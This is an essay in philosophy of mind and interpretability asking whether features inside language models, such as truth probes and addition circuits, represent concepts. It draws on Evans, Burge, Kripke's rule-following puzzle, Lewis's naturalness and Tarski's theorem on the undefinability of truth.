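The philosopher Gareth Evans made this demand precise in 1982. His *Generality Constraint* holds that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that Paris is crowded and that Athens is hot can also think that Paris is hot and that Athens is crowded. The constraint is about which thoughts people can have, whether or not they believe them.

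Evans held that the thought that an object is F draws on two separable abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes them as the capacity to think of the object and a conception of what it is to be F. With ten cities and ten properties, 20 abilities are enough for 100 thoughts, one for each pairing of a city with a property. If each thought were a separate skill, it would be hard to explain why someone who acquires a new concept, such as "flooded", can immediately apply it to all ten cities.

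In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck separates the pattern from this explanation of it. The weak form of the constraint states only the pattern, and a phrasebook that happened to list all 100 sentences would satisfy it. The strong form adds that the ability to think that a is F breaks down into the abilities to think of a and to think of things as F, and that these two abilities explain the pattern. Heck argues that only the strong form gives us a reason to say that thoughts have concepts as parts.

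For neural networks, this means that behavioural tests can support the weak form but can't establish the strong one. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that transformers, the standard design for language models, were almost perfect on artificial tests that recombined known words within familiar grammatical structures, but failed almost completely when the tests required new structures, such as deeper nesting of phrases. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the tests. Evidence for the strong form has to come from inside the network. Researchers have found that, on some tasks, language models link an entity to its attribute by adding vectors that mark the two as belonging together. This mechanism looks more like the separable parts Evans had in mind than a phrasebook does.

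Evans did not apply the constraint to perception. People can see differences between shades of red for which they have no separate concepts, so they may judge two samples that look different to be simply "red". Heck thinks the deeper reason is that perception lacks the separable parts of a thought. For example, the mental map that guides someone around Boston represents where things are, but no map is the negation of that map, and no map represents that either one person's map or another's is right. Moving one landmark on the map changes that landmark's relations to many others. We could write down everything the map represents as a long list of sentences, but nothing in the map corresponds to their order or structure.

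Duhau doubts that any plausible reading of the constraint is nontrivially true of thought and also false of perception. The weak form seems to hold for much of perception. Someone who can see a red square and a green circle can presumably also see a green square and a red circle. Heck's case therefore depends on the strong form, and on whether seeing a red square involves two separable abilities.

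Philosophers also disagree about how far the constraint reaches within thought. Evans restricted it to sensible pairings of objects and properties. Elisabeth Camp, an American philosopher, argued against this restriction in 2004. "Julius Caesar is a prime number" is absurd, but anyone with both concepts can understand it well enough to reject it and to infer from it, for example, that some Roman was a prime number. On this view, a thinker who has the concept of truth should be able to consider whether "The number seven is in France" is true. A system that could judge only sensible statements about places would not fully have that concept.

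Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues that some mental states violate the constraint. The main example is the approximate sense of number, which people share with many animals and which works without counting. How well it distinguishes two numbers depends on their ratio. Suppose an animal can tell two numbers apart only if the larger is at least a fifth greater than the smaller. It can represent that 40 pecks are fewer than 50 and that 36 are fewer than 45, because in each case the larger number is 25 per cent greater. If it could freely recombine its representations of these numbers, it could also represent that 36 pecks are fewer than 40. But it can't, because 40 is only 11 per cent more than 36.

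The argument works only if the limit lies in the animal's representations themselves, rather than in noise in its nervous system that prevents it from acting on the supposedly missing thought. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, gives some support for placing the limit in the representations, arguing that people often perceive magnitudes using analog vehicles, which help explain why the contents are analog too. If an animal represents 36 and 40 by two quantities in its brain that are almost the same, imprecision is part of how it represents number.

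Beck concludes that these states have content that is not conceptual. They are still about number and can be wrong about it. So a state that violates the Generality Constraint may not involve a concept, but it can still represent something. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one, so even thought may not recombine as freely as Evans supposed.

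### Content without concepts

Philosophers call the content of a state *nonconceptual* if a creature can be in that state without the concepts we would use to say what it represents. Evans introduced the idea for perception, and Christopher Peacocke developed it in most detail. On Peacocke's account, a visual experience represents a *scenario*, a way of filling the space around the viewer. For every point the viewer can just distinguish, the scenario specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity and colour. The experience is correct if the surroundings match the scenario. The viewer can have this experience without a concept of orientation or of any exact shade.

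States at early stages of processing are a closer comparison for a truth feature than scenarios are, because truth isn't something we see. On David Marr's theory of vision, the brain registers *zero-crossings*, which mark places where the brightness of an image changes sharply. Few people who can see have ever heard of them. Linguists similarly credit speakers with knowledge of grammatical rules that most speakers couldn't state. These states are cut off from a person's beliefs, so the person can't use them in ordinary reasoning. A truth feature might be like this if later layers used it for one narrow purpose and the model could do nothing else with it. The philosopher John McDowell holds that such states have only "as if" content, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conflicts with both the practice of cognitive science and several philosophical accounts of it.

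Heck notes that calling perception "nonconceptual" can mean two things. On the *state view*, a person can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content, but that content may be of the same kind as a belief's. On the *content view*, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. For example, a perception's content might be a layout of space, and a belief's a structured proposition. The observation that we see more shades than we have concepts for supports only the state view, because it concerns who can be in the state, not what kind of content the state has.

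The state view would most directly let a feature be about truth in a model that has no concept of truth. On this view, the feature could have the same content as a person's belief that a certain statement is true. The content view doesn't establish this on its own. If the feature's content differs in kind from a belief's, we still need to explain how it could be about truth. A scenario couldn't be, since it describes only surfaces.

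José Luis Bermúdez objects that the state view doesn't explain why some states require concepts and others don't. The natural explanation is the content view, which says that the states have different kinds of content. But the difference could instead lie in how the states get their content. If teleological theories are right, a truth feature has its content because of what it has the function of indicating, so it can have that content whatever else the model can do. A belief's content, by contrast, may depend partly on the inferences the belief supports, and making those inferences requires concepts.

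Josefa Toribio takes the objection further, arguing that a description of a state's content should be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, so we shouldn't credit a creature that lacks concepts with contents made of concepts. A feature could still be about truth. Philosophers who follow Bertrand Russell take contents to consist of objects and properties, not concepts. On that view, the content of a high score could be a statement together with the property of being true.

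### Arthritis in the thigh

Even people who use a concept in ordinary beliefs may understand it badly. Tyler Burge described the best-known case in 1979. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it stiffens his joints and is common in older people. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

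It seems clear that the man in Burge's example had a false belief about arthritis, even though his use of the word also fits a broader ailment that can affect both joints and thighs. If his belief had been about that ailment, it might have been true. To show that it was about arthritis, Burge imagines the man with the same body and history in a community where "arthritis" does apply to the broader ailment. There he says the same words, and his belief is true, but it isn't about arthritis. Nothing inside him has changed, so the difference in content has to come from how the people around him use the word.

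We face the same choice with the early-layer city feature, which either misrepresents truth or accurately represents something else. We have a reason to say the man is wrong, because he treats other people's usage as the standard for his own. He shows this by accepting the doctor's correction instead of replying that he meant something different. Burge recognized that this reasoning has limits, since someone who thought "orangutan" was the name of a fruit drink would not usually count as having a false belief about apes.

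Language models learn their words from people, so perhaps they can also defer to people about what those words mean. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* defends a version of this idea using Evans's account of names. A community associates a body of information with each name. *Producers* have direct dealings with the thing named and can add to the information, while *consumers* only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still refer to Aristotle when we use it. A language model is a consumer of every name it uses. It has stored much of the associated information, since it can answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase its answers. If the same holds for other words, a model can use "true" with its ordinary meaning even if it understands truth poorly.

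The main difficulty is that speakers usually intend something by their words. Saul Kripke held that a name refers to a thing through a chain of speakers going back to its first use, and that each speaker must intend to refer to the same thing as the person they learned the name from. Otherwise, anyone who called their dog "Castro" would be talking about the Cuban leader. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. It is unclear whether a language model can have such intentions, so *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* drops the requirement and suggests that later parts of a conversation could settle which Castro is meant.

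The paper reaches the same result from Ruth Millikan's theory of language, which holds that a word gets its meaning from the reasons people have kept using it. Those reasons help explain a language model's words, since the model learned from text how people use them. By contrast, if an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, the marks are meaningless because those reasons do not help explain them. Millière and Buckner describe several related proposals. Emma Borg argues that a model's words have meaning through "semantic deference" to the community, and Jessica Pepp argues that reference can pass from one user to the next by mechanical repetition, without any intention.

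This applies only to the words in a model's output, because the community has a practice for using the word "true" but not for using a direction at layer 4. A model could therefore write "true" with its ordinary meaning while its early-layer feature is about close association.

Burge's argument applies to the man's belief as well as his words. But his belief is closely tied to the word "arthritis". He would use the word to express the belief, and he gives the belief up when the doctor corrects his use of the word. We could argue similarly that a feature inherits its content from the word "true" if the feature controlled when the model applied the word, and if correcting the model's use of the word also changed the feature's responses. Nobody has shown this for the early-layer feature. The proposals that require the least of a speaker are the least helpful here. If mechanical repetition is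 enough for reference, a model's words can refer whether or not it ever responds to correction, and we lose the reason for treating its internal states as mistakes.

### Examples and meanings

During most of its training, a network can't ask an expert what a concept means. In image classification, it learns from labelled examples, and researchers often look for concepts inside it with further sets of examples. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, explains that such examples give only part of a concept's *extension*, which for "cat" is all the cats there are. People can label the pictures because they already know what "cat" means, but many different meanings fit the same partial extension. For example, when a detector responds to the part of a photograph that shows an aeroplane, the network may instead be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, as Räz (2023) points out in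 *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*.

Similarly, the city statements give only part of the extension of "true statement", and "close association" fits that part too. Räz suggests that we can credit a network with more of a concept's meaning if it represents some of the inferences that go with the concept, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. There is some evidence that networks do this. One network learned to detect aeroplanes in order to recognize airfields and hangars, although nobody had labelled aeroplanes for it. For truth, one of the most basic inferences is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A feature that ignores "not" doesn't capture this inference, even if it works well on statements without negation.

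Räz also recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network, since we can be more confident in a concept if different methods find it independently. This would help with errors specific to one method, but not if all the methods relied on plain city statements, because each could detect association instead of truth.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires more than a match with examples. A part of the network must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must take away the concept's role in the network's predictions. These conditions resemble Harding's requirements of information and use. Freiesleben also stresses that learning a concept is a matter of degree. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but go wrong when one is negative.

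Freiesleben finds mixed evidence on whether networks learn human concepts. Developers can adapt an image network to a new task with little extra training, so it must have learned more than the quirks of its original data. But noise that people can't see may cause a network to label a panda as a gibbon, which suggests it relies partly on patterns people don't use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

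The doubts are greatest about single units. In one influential study of image networks, even the best examples of a unit matching a concept had an overlap of at most 30 per cent, and any overlap above 4 per cent counted as a match. Removing units usually had only a small effect on how well the network recognized the corresponding class. These results don't count directly against truth directions, which combine thousands of numbers, but a truth direction should still have to meet Freiesleben's condition about its role in predictions.

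Freiesleben also reports Florian Boge's argument that networks develop *functional concept proxies*, which stand in for a concept in certain contexts but do not capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. This idea fits partial representation well. The early-layer city feature could be a proxy for truth that is useful only for plain statements.

### Wheels and cars

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, examined whether language models grasp the relation between a part and a whole. If a wheel is part of a car, the car is not part of the wheel. Proietti and Lenci call this property antisymmetry, which means that two different things cannot each be part of the other.

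One set of part-whole pairs came from people's descriptions of common objects, and another came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. GPT-4, Llama-2-7b and its chat version answered questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" Whenever a model answered correctly, it was also asked the reverse, "Is the car a part of the wheel?" A model counted as knowing a pair only if it got both answers right.

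GPT-4 did best, but it met this standard on only 69 per cent of the ConceptNet pairs, and on 66 per cent when the task was to judge statements instead of answering questions. It did better on the pairs from people's descriptions. The Llama models scored around chance or far below it.

Yet the models were very good at listing parts. GPT-4 produced more than 11,000, and 97.5 per cent of those Proietti and Lenci checked were correct. When they tested GPT-4 on its own list, it answered both questions correctly for 81 per cent of the pairs.

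The figure of 69 per cent depends on GPT-4's knowledge of the parts as well as its grasp of antisymmetry. Many of the parts in ConceptNet are rare or technical, and a model that got the original question wrong failed the pair whatever it would have said about the reverse. The result for GPT-4's own list is better evidence about antisymmetry, because the model had already named those parts correctly. These models date from 2023, and current ones may do better on both tests.

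Proietti and Lenci also tested the Llama models without asking questions, by comparing the probabilities they assigned to pairs of sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car" and "The car is a part of the wheel". The correct sentence was more probable for about three-quarters of the pairs. For made-up pairs such as a zebra and a table, where neither order is right, neither sentence was clearly more probable.

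They then looked for a part–whole direction in the Llama models. For each pair, they subtracted the vector for the whole from the vector for the part and compared this difference with the average difference for all the other pairs. If the model represented the relation in a general way, each difference should have pointed roughly along that average. About 70 per cent pointed at least slightly that way. The results were much clearer when they computed separate directions for parts of vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds. In the chat model, the pairs in each group averaged between 32 and 44 on their own group's direction but between −2 and 9 on the others, where 0 means no alignment.

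Proietti and Lenci conclude that the models lack a general representation of the part-whole relation, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They took the vectors from the tables that convert words to vectors and back, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. A model could still work out the relation in its middle layers, where it can combine "wheel", "part" and "car", just as truth probes began to handle "not" only in the middle layers.

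GPT-4's failure on its own list shows what grasping the relation would add to correct answers. If someone tells us that a blick is part of a dax, we can conclude that a dax is not part of a blick, even if we don't know what either of them is. A system that has only learned which parts go with which wholes has no basis for this conclusion. Similarly, someone who grasps truth and learns that an unfamiliar statement is true can conclude that its negation is false, and some philosophers say that a belief must have this kind of coherence. If a system grasps a property or relation, we therefore have a reason to expect it to succeed on untested cases.

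A grasp of the concept can also give us a reason to call something an error. If a model corrected its reversed scores, as the man with arthritis corrects his belief, it would be more plausible that the scores had been about truth all along. But a grasp of truth would belong to the model as a whole, and it would not settle what one part of the model, such as the city feature, is about. And a model that could draw no inferences about truth might still contain a feature whose function is to indicate truth.

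## Can a finite set of tests show that the unrestricted property is represented?

Any test of a feature covers a limited number of cases, but truth applies to more statements than anyone could test. Addition raises the same problem in a simpler form. People who can add can work out sums that nobody has written down, yet the sums they have done so far also fit rules other than addition. Saul Kripke based an argument on this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

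Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. We ask them for 68 + 57 and they say 125. A sceptic objects that they should have said 5, because until now they have used "plus" for a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone who had correctly answered all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 would have given the same answers whether they meant plus or quus. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that the person remembers every past answer perfectly, but challenges us to name a fact about the person that made "plus" mean addition.

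The person might say that they learned a general method of counting out x marbles and y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. But perhaps "count" has always meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps if either had 57 or more marbles. If we explain "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

Kripke did not believe that people mean quus. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he suggested that we can properly say someone means addition if their answers agree with ours in enough cases. Applying this standard to a truth feature would mean comparing its scores with human labels, as researchers already do with an ordinary test set.

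### What the person would have said

The most natural reply is that what someone meant depends on their *dispositions*, or what they would do if asked, as well as on their past answers. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, on this view, the person meant plus because they would have said 125 if we had asked for 68 + 57 last year. Researchers can check a network's dispositions directly by running it on new inputs.

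This rules out quus, but not every function like it. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. We can define a function that matches addition for all numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "skaddition". Any disposition the person has to add numbers fits both functions. Networks have the same limitation, because a language model can only take in text up to a certain length.

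Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects also have dispositions they could never exercise. A glass on earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps people are likewise disposed to give the sum of enormous numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Paul Boghossian's answer. We can imagine the same glass on Alpha Centauri without changing it, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Someone given that brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean they now have the potential to be world champion.

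How a network compares with the glass depends on how it adds. If it repeats one step for every digit, a longer sum takes more repetitions but no new parts. If it has a separate part for each range of numbers, a longer sum would need parts it doesn't have.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that Smith is adding badly. But if what Smith would say determines what Smith means by "+", then Smith's "+" stands for a function that gives 28, and the answer is right. This is the disjunction problem applied to arithmetic. Jared Warren tried to solve it by counting only what people do in normal conditions, when they are sober and rested, and by requiring that the share of wrong answers approach zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone in these conditions could still mean a quus-like function and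 be giving wrong answers by that function's standard. Smith may also forget to carry just as often in normal conditions.

Language models make mistakes of this kind. *AI-rithmetic*, a study from February 2026, found that all the leading models it tested became worse at adding as the numbers grew longer. It attributes between 63 and 92 per cent of the errors made by three 2025 models to two kinds of slip. In one, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These slips look random. If a model gets each of these borderline columns wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 67 per cent for p = 0.02 and n = 20. Random slips don't follow any definite function, so it is natural to call them errors in addition. In the other kind of slip, the model misaligns the digits. This often recurs at regular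 intervals as the numbers get longer, perhaps because of how the software splits them into tokens. For these slips, a strict dispositional theory would imply that the model, like Smith, correctly computes some other function.

### Truth and its rivals

A test set for truth needs statements that researchers can label with confidence and that the model has had a chance to learn about. This leaves out "Humans have free will" and most claims about the future. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that many other properties coincide with truth on the remaining statements. For example, a feature might track whether the scientific community accepts a statement, whether it is true and most Westerners believe it, or whether it is true and easy to verify online. A probe that detected one of these would score as well on the test set as a probe that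 detected truth.

These rivals are more worrying than quus, which nobody expects a real person to follow. A language model learns from what people write, so keeping track of what they believe would help it predict text. People also want a truth feature mainly for statements they can't check themselves, which is where the rivals are most likely to differ from truth.

Researchers can sometimes rule out a rival to the hypothesis that a feature represents truth. To test the rival "true and believed by most Westerners", they could use the statement that people use more than ten per cent of their brains, which is true but which most Westerners may not believe. "True and easily verifiable online" is harder to rule out, because the test would need a true statement that the researchers can label and the model has learned, but that nobody could easily check.

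Another approach uses no labels and tests whether a feature respects logic. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. So if a feature expresses degrees of confidence, its values for "the number is even" and "the number is odd" should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that too many properties pass such tests. One example is being true at w, where w is a possible world (a complete way things could have been) in which Paris is in Italy. At w, "Paris is in Italy" is true, its negation is false, and "Paris is in Italy and seven is larger than two" is true. Being true at w obeys the same logical laws as being true, so a feature that tracked it would be perfectly coherent but wrong about where Paris is.

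Herrmann and Levinstein say that "true and easily verifiable" also passes, but this seems right only if the tests are limited to verifiable statements. Nobody can verify either statement about the stars, so a feature for this property should give both a value near 0, and the two values would not add up to 1. Accuracy and coherence therefore rule out more together than either does alone, since accuracy on city statements excludes the world where Paris is in Italy and coherence on unverifiable statements counts against "true and easily verifiable". But a feature could still track truth at a world that matches ours on every statement in the test set and differs somewhere else, which is the counterpart of quus. Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the same method of reading the feature work across subjects and that the model use the feature to produce its output, but a feature for truth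 at that world could pass these tests too.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Poulis and colleagues tested their city probe on 478 statements. If such a probe were wrong about 2 per cent of city statements, a sample of that size would typically estimate its error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, and a sample a hundred times larger to within about 0.06. More city statements tell us more precisely how well the probe does on city statements. Bayes' theorem shows why they do not help us choose between truth and close association. Let T be the hypothesis that the feature tracks truth, A the hypothesis that it tracks association, and D the test results:

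P(T|D) / P(A|D) = [P(D|T) / P(D|A)] × [P(T) / P(A)]

The left side is the odds of T against A after the test, and the last term is the odds before it. On plain city statements T and A predict the same scores, so the middle term is 1 and the odds don't change, however many statements we test. But if T gives "The city of Paris is not in France" a 95 per cent chance of a low score and A gives it 5 per cent, a single low score multiplies the odds by 19.

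A model faces a similar obstacle during training. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a language model cannot learn the full meaning of "every" from finite examples. Suppose a model has learned to judge "Every object is blue" for lists of ten objects and is then given lists of thirteen. Each of the three new objects may or may not be blue, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to continue a list. In one version of the proof, the model initially favours none of the possible rules for longer lists, and its training does not make it favour the rule that accepts only the all-blue continuation.

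This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the model starts out favouring no rule over any other. A learner like that could not generalize at all. Real networks do generalize, so something in their design or training must favour some rules over others. We then need to know whether they favour the rules we would.

### Natural properties

David Lewis argued in 1983 that when several properties fit everything we have said using a word, the best interpretation assigns the word the most *natural* of them. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Everything that people have called "green" so far is also grue, but green is the more natural property because green things resemble one another more than grue things do. Similarly, quadding is, in Lewis's words, "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another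 with large ones. If nothing in a person amounts to an intention to treat small and large numbers differently, then the person means to add.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to the appeal to naturalness. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics also point out that people usually know what they mean without working out which interpretation is most natural. The second objection matters much less for a truth feature, since we don't expect a network to know by introspection what its features represent.

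Lewis's principle counts strongly against truth at a world that differs from ours only in some untested respect, because describing that world means describing ours and adding an exception. It also counts against "true and easily verifiable online", which adds a second condition to truth. But like Bergman's appeal to natural similarity, it does little against close association. It also does little against being widely believed. And the property that is simplest to describe in English may not be the easiest for a network to learn from text.

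### Tests that separate named rivals

Researchers can instead list the likely rival hypotheses and design a test for which they predict different results. If the hypotheses predict the same output for every input, the test has to intervene inside the network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) does this to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model could move directly from August to February on a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

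Feucht and colleagues took the part of the model's layer 18 state that carried the result of a month question and copied it into the model while it worked on an ordinary sum. If the model had gone round the circle, there would have been no 14 to copy. In over 60 per cent of cases the model gave the sum that the second account predicts, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Two questions that both had the answer "September" could produce different numbers, 9 and 21. Even when the model had named the wrong month, 63 per cent of the interventions produced the right sum.

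Further testing can also show that a result has a weaker explanation than it first appeared to. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found twelve neurons that seemed to help a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, choose between two capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, with no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital.

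These tests can only distinguish between rival hypotheses that researchers have thought of. The result for Llama favours adding over going round the circle, but not over quadding, because quadding 6 and 8 also gives 14.

### Inspecting the mechanism

A network that quadded would need something to make it behave differently for numbers of 57 or more. Researchers who understand how a network gets its answers can look for such a thing without testing every sum.

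The best-known success dates from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network represents numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network can find the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. This formula holds for all angles, so the mechanism explains why the network succeeds on every pair of numbers, including pairs not in its training data.

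*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes research, including a 2025 paper by Nikankin and colleagues, which argues that large language models do not learn an algorithm for arithmetic and instead rely on heuristics that apply to limited ranges of numbers. For example, one neuron might favour answers between 120 and 130 and another might favour answers that end in 5, and together they would pick out 125. Such a model would be close to a real quadder, because it could get every familiar sum right and fail just outside the ranges that its heuristics cover.

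More recent work suggests the contrast is less sharp. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help to compute sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Each group of these neurons computes the sum modulo a different number (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). The modulo-2 group, for example, only distinguishes odd sums from even ones. Despite each resembling a heuristic, the groups together form something much closer to an algorithm. Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while doing the same to all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

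*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that this discovery supports trusting the model on new sums, provided that the model still uses the mechanism and the mechanism still controls the output. This condition is needed because a mechanism cannot explain success on inputs where the model does not use it.

The mechanism also seems to be less general than addition. The numbers 14 and 114 differ by 100, which is a multiple of the size of every circle, so they fall at the same point on all six. If the 28 neurons compute only these circles, they cannot distinguish 14 from 114, which would fit the model's tendency to answer 114 instead of 14. On their own, they would add modulo 100, which matches addition only for sums below 100, so something else would have to supply the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues, who tested numbers from 1 to 100, think they may have missed neurons for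 larger circles.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) reports no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or depend on memorization and heuristics, and suggests they probably do both. It also questions whether the addition circuits found so far are unique or faithful to what models do, given that carrying is essential to addition. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* suggests that the training data of large models never required them to carry systematically. A small model trained on multiplication developed an explicit representation of the carry when the format put spaces between the digits.

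Inspection may also help with the problem of error. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, their internal states cluster around ten points, one for each digit, and that errors are common when a state falls between these points. A state halfway between 4 and 5 looks like a failure to settle on a digit. That is easier to call a mistake than a state at the point for the wrong digit, which is where Smith's might be.

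### Several faithful interpretations

Researchers often explain a network's behaviour on a task by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour, and then interpreting what the circuit does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows that one circuit can have several faithful interpretations. An interpretation depends on how much detail we keep and which parts of the circuit we group together. At one extreme, the whole circuit counts as an interpretation of itself.

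Interpretations at different levels of detail can all be right, but interpretations at the same level can conflict. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that could each compute the function on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow these down to one.

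*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an example to show why choosing the simplest explanation can fail and how interventions may help. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either A or B alone is enough to reproduce the outputs, so the two simplest explanations tie. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if only B mattered. The same test on B shows that both matter. In larger networks, finding a set of interventions that determines which explanation is correct is an open problem.

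*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of the same ambiguity in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and altered twelve neurons to make the models prefer the intermediate answer, France. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, either of two groups of neurons with no members in common was enough to produce the change.

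However, different accounts of how a network works can agree about what it computes. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, and all the interpretations of a perfect circuit give the same answers for all four. Generality is in doubt when two interpretations agree on the tested inputs but disagree elsewhere. This can happen under Sun and Toneva's definition of faithfulness, which applies to a chosen set of inputs. If the set contains only sums below 100, "adds" and "adds modulo 100" could both be faithful interpretations of the 28 neurons.

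Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that the effect of an intervention may fit several accounts of what a component does. They advise researchers to state exactly what operation they think the component performs, then work out what should change under the intervention and what should stay the same. For the 28 neurons, this could mean copying their values from a sum above 100 into another sum and checking whether the hundreds digit transfers.

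This approach suits addition because we know a procedure that works for every pair of numbers and can compare a mechanism with it. It suits only some aspects of truth, such as negation. If a mechanism reversed the model's classification of a statement as true or false whenever "not" came before it, that would explain success on negated statements about any subject, as long as the model classified the plain statements correctly. But to classify a statement about where Paris is correctly, the model needs a fact about Paris, and understanding how it retrieves that fact gives us no reason to expect it to classify statements about free will correctly.

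## Can anything represent truth in full generality?

Even a feature that correctly classified statements about cities, sums and free will would still be wrong about some statements, however it was trained. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language expressive enough to describe its own sentences cannot define truth for all of them. A version of this argument applies to truth probes, although it rules out less than it may seem to.

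Tarski wanted a definition that fitted the ordinary idea that a sentence is true when things are as it says. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gives the example that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This looks trivial, but its two halves are about different things. The first half is about an English sentence, which the quotation marks name, and the second half is about snow. The general pattern is a schema:

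X is true if and only if p

Here p can be any sentence of the language, and X is a name for that sentence. Tarski counted a definition of truth as adequate only if it implied every instance of the schema. He called each instance a "partial definition of truth" because it explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. A complete definition would have to cover all the instances, as if they were joined by "and", and most languages have infinitely many sentences. Together the instances determine which sentences are true, so any two adequate definitions apply to the same sentences.

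The schema produces a contradiction when applied to the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." The resulting instance implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski attributed this to languages that can name their own sentences and also contain a word "true" that obeys the schema for all of them. He proposed defining truth for one language, the *object language*, in another, the *metalanguage*, which has to be "essentially richer" than the first. Defining truth for the metalanguage takes a third language, and so on without end.

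Truth for a given language can therefore be defined completely, but only from outside that language. Tarski thought that truth could be defined only approximately for English, because nobody can say exactly which expressions are English sentences.

### The diagonal argument

The liar can arise even in arithmetic, whose sentences are about numbers. If we give every sentence and formula of arithmetic a code number, as Kurt Gödel did, some statements about numbers also describe sentences. Suppose formula number 12 is "x is greater than 5", where x marks a blank. Putting the formula's own number into the blank gives "12 is greater than 5". Arithmetic can describe any mechanical calculation, including the one that finds the code number of the resulting sentence.

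Suppose someone offers a formula, True(x), and claims it holds for the code numbers of all true sentences of arithmetic and nothing else. We can test this claim as follows.

1. Write the formula "Formula number x, with x put into its blank, is not True." Arithmetic can express this because it can describe the substitution and, by assumption, contains True.
2. This formula has a code number of its own. Call it d.
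3. Put d into the blank. The result is a sentence, L: "Formula number d, with d put into its blank, is not True."
4. Formula number d is the formula in step 1, and putting d into its blank gives L. So L says that L is not True.
5. If True holds of L, then L is false. If True does not hold of L, then L is true. Either way, True gives the wrong result for L.

No formula of arithmetic can define truth for arithmetic. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) proves this theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof.

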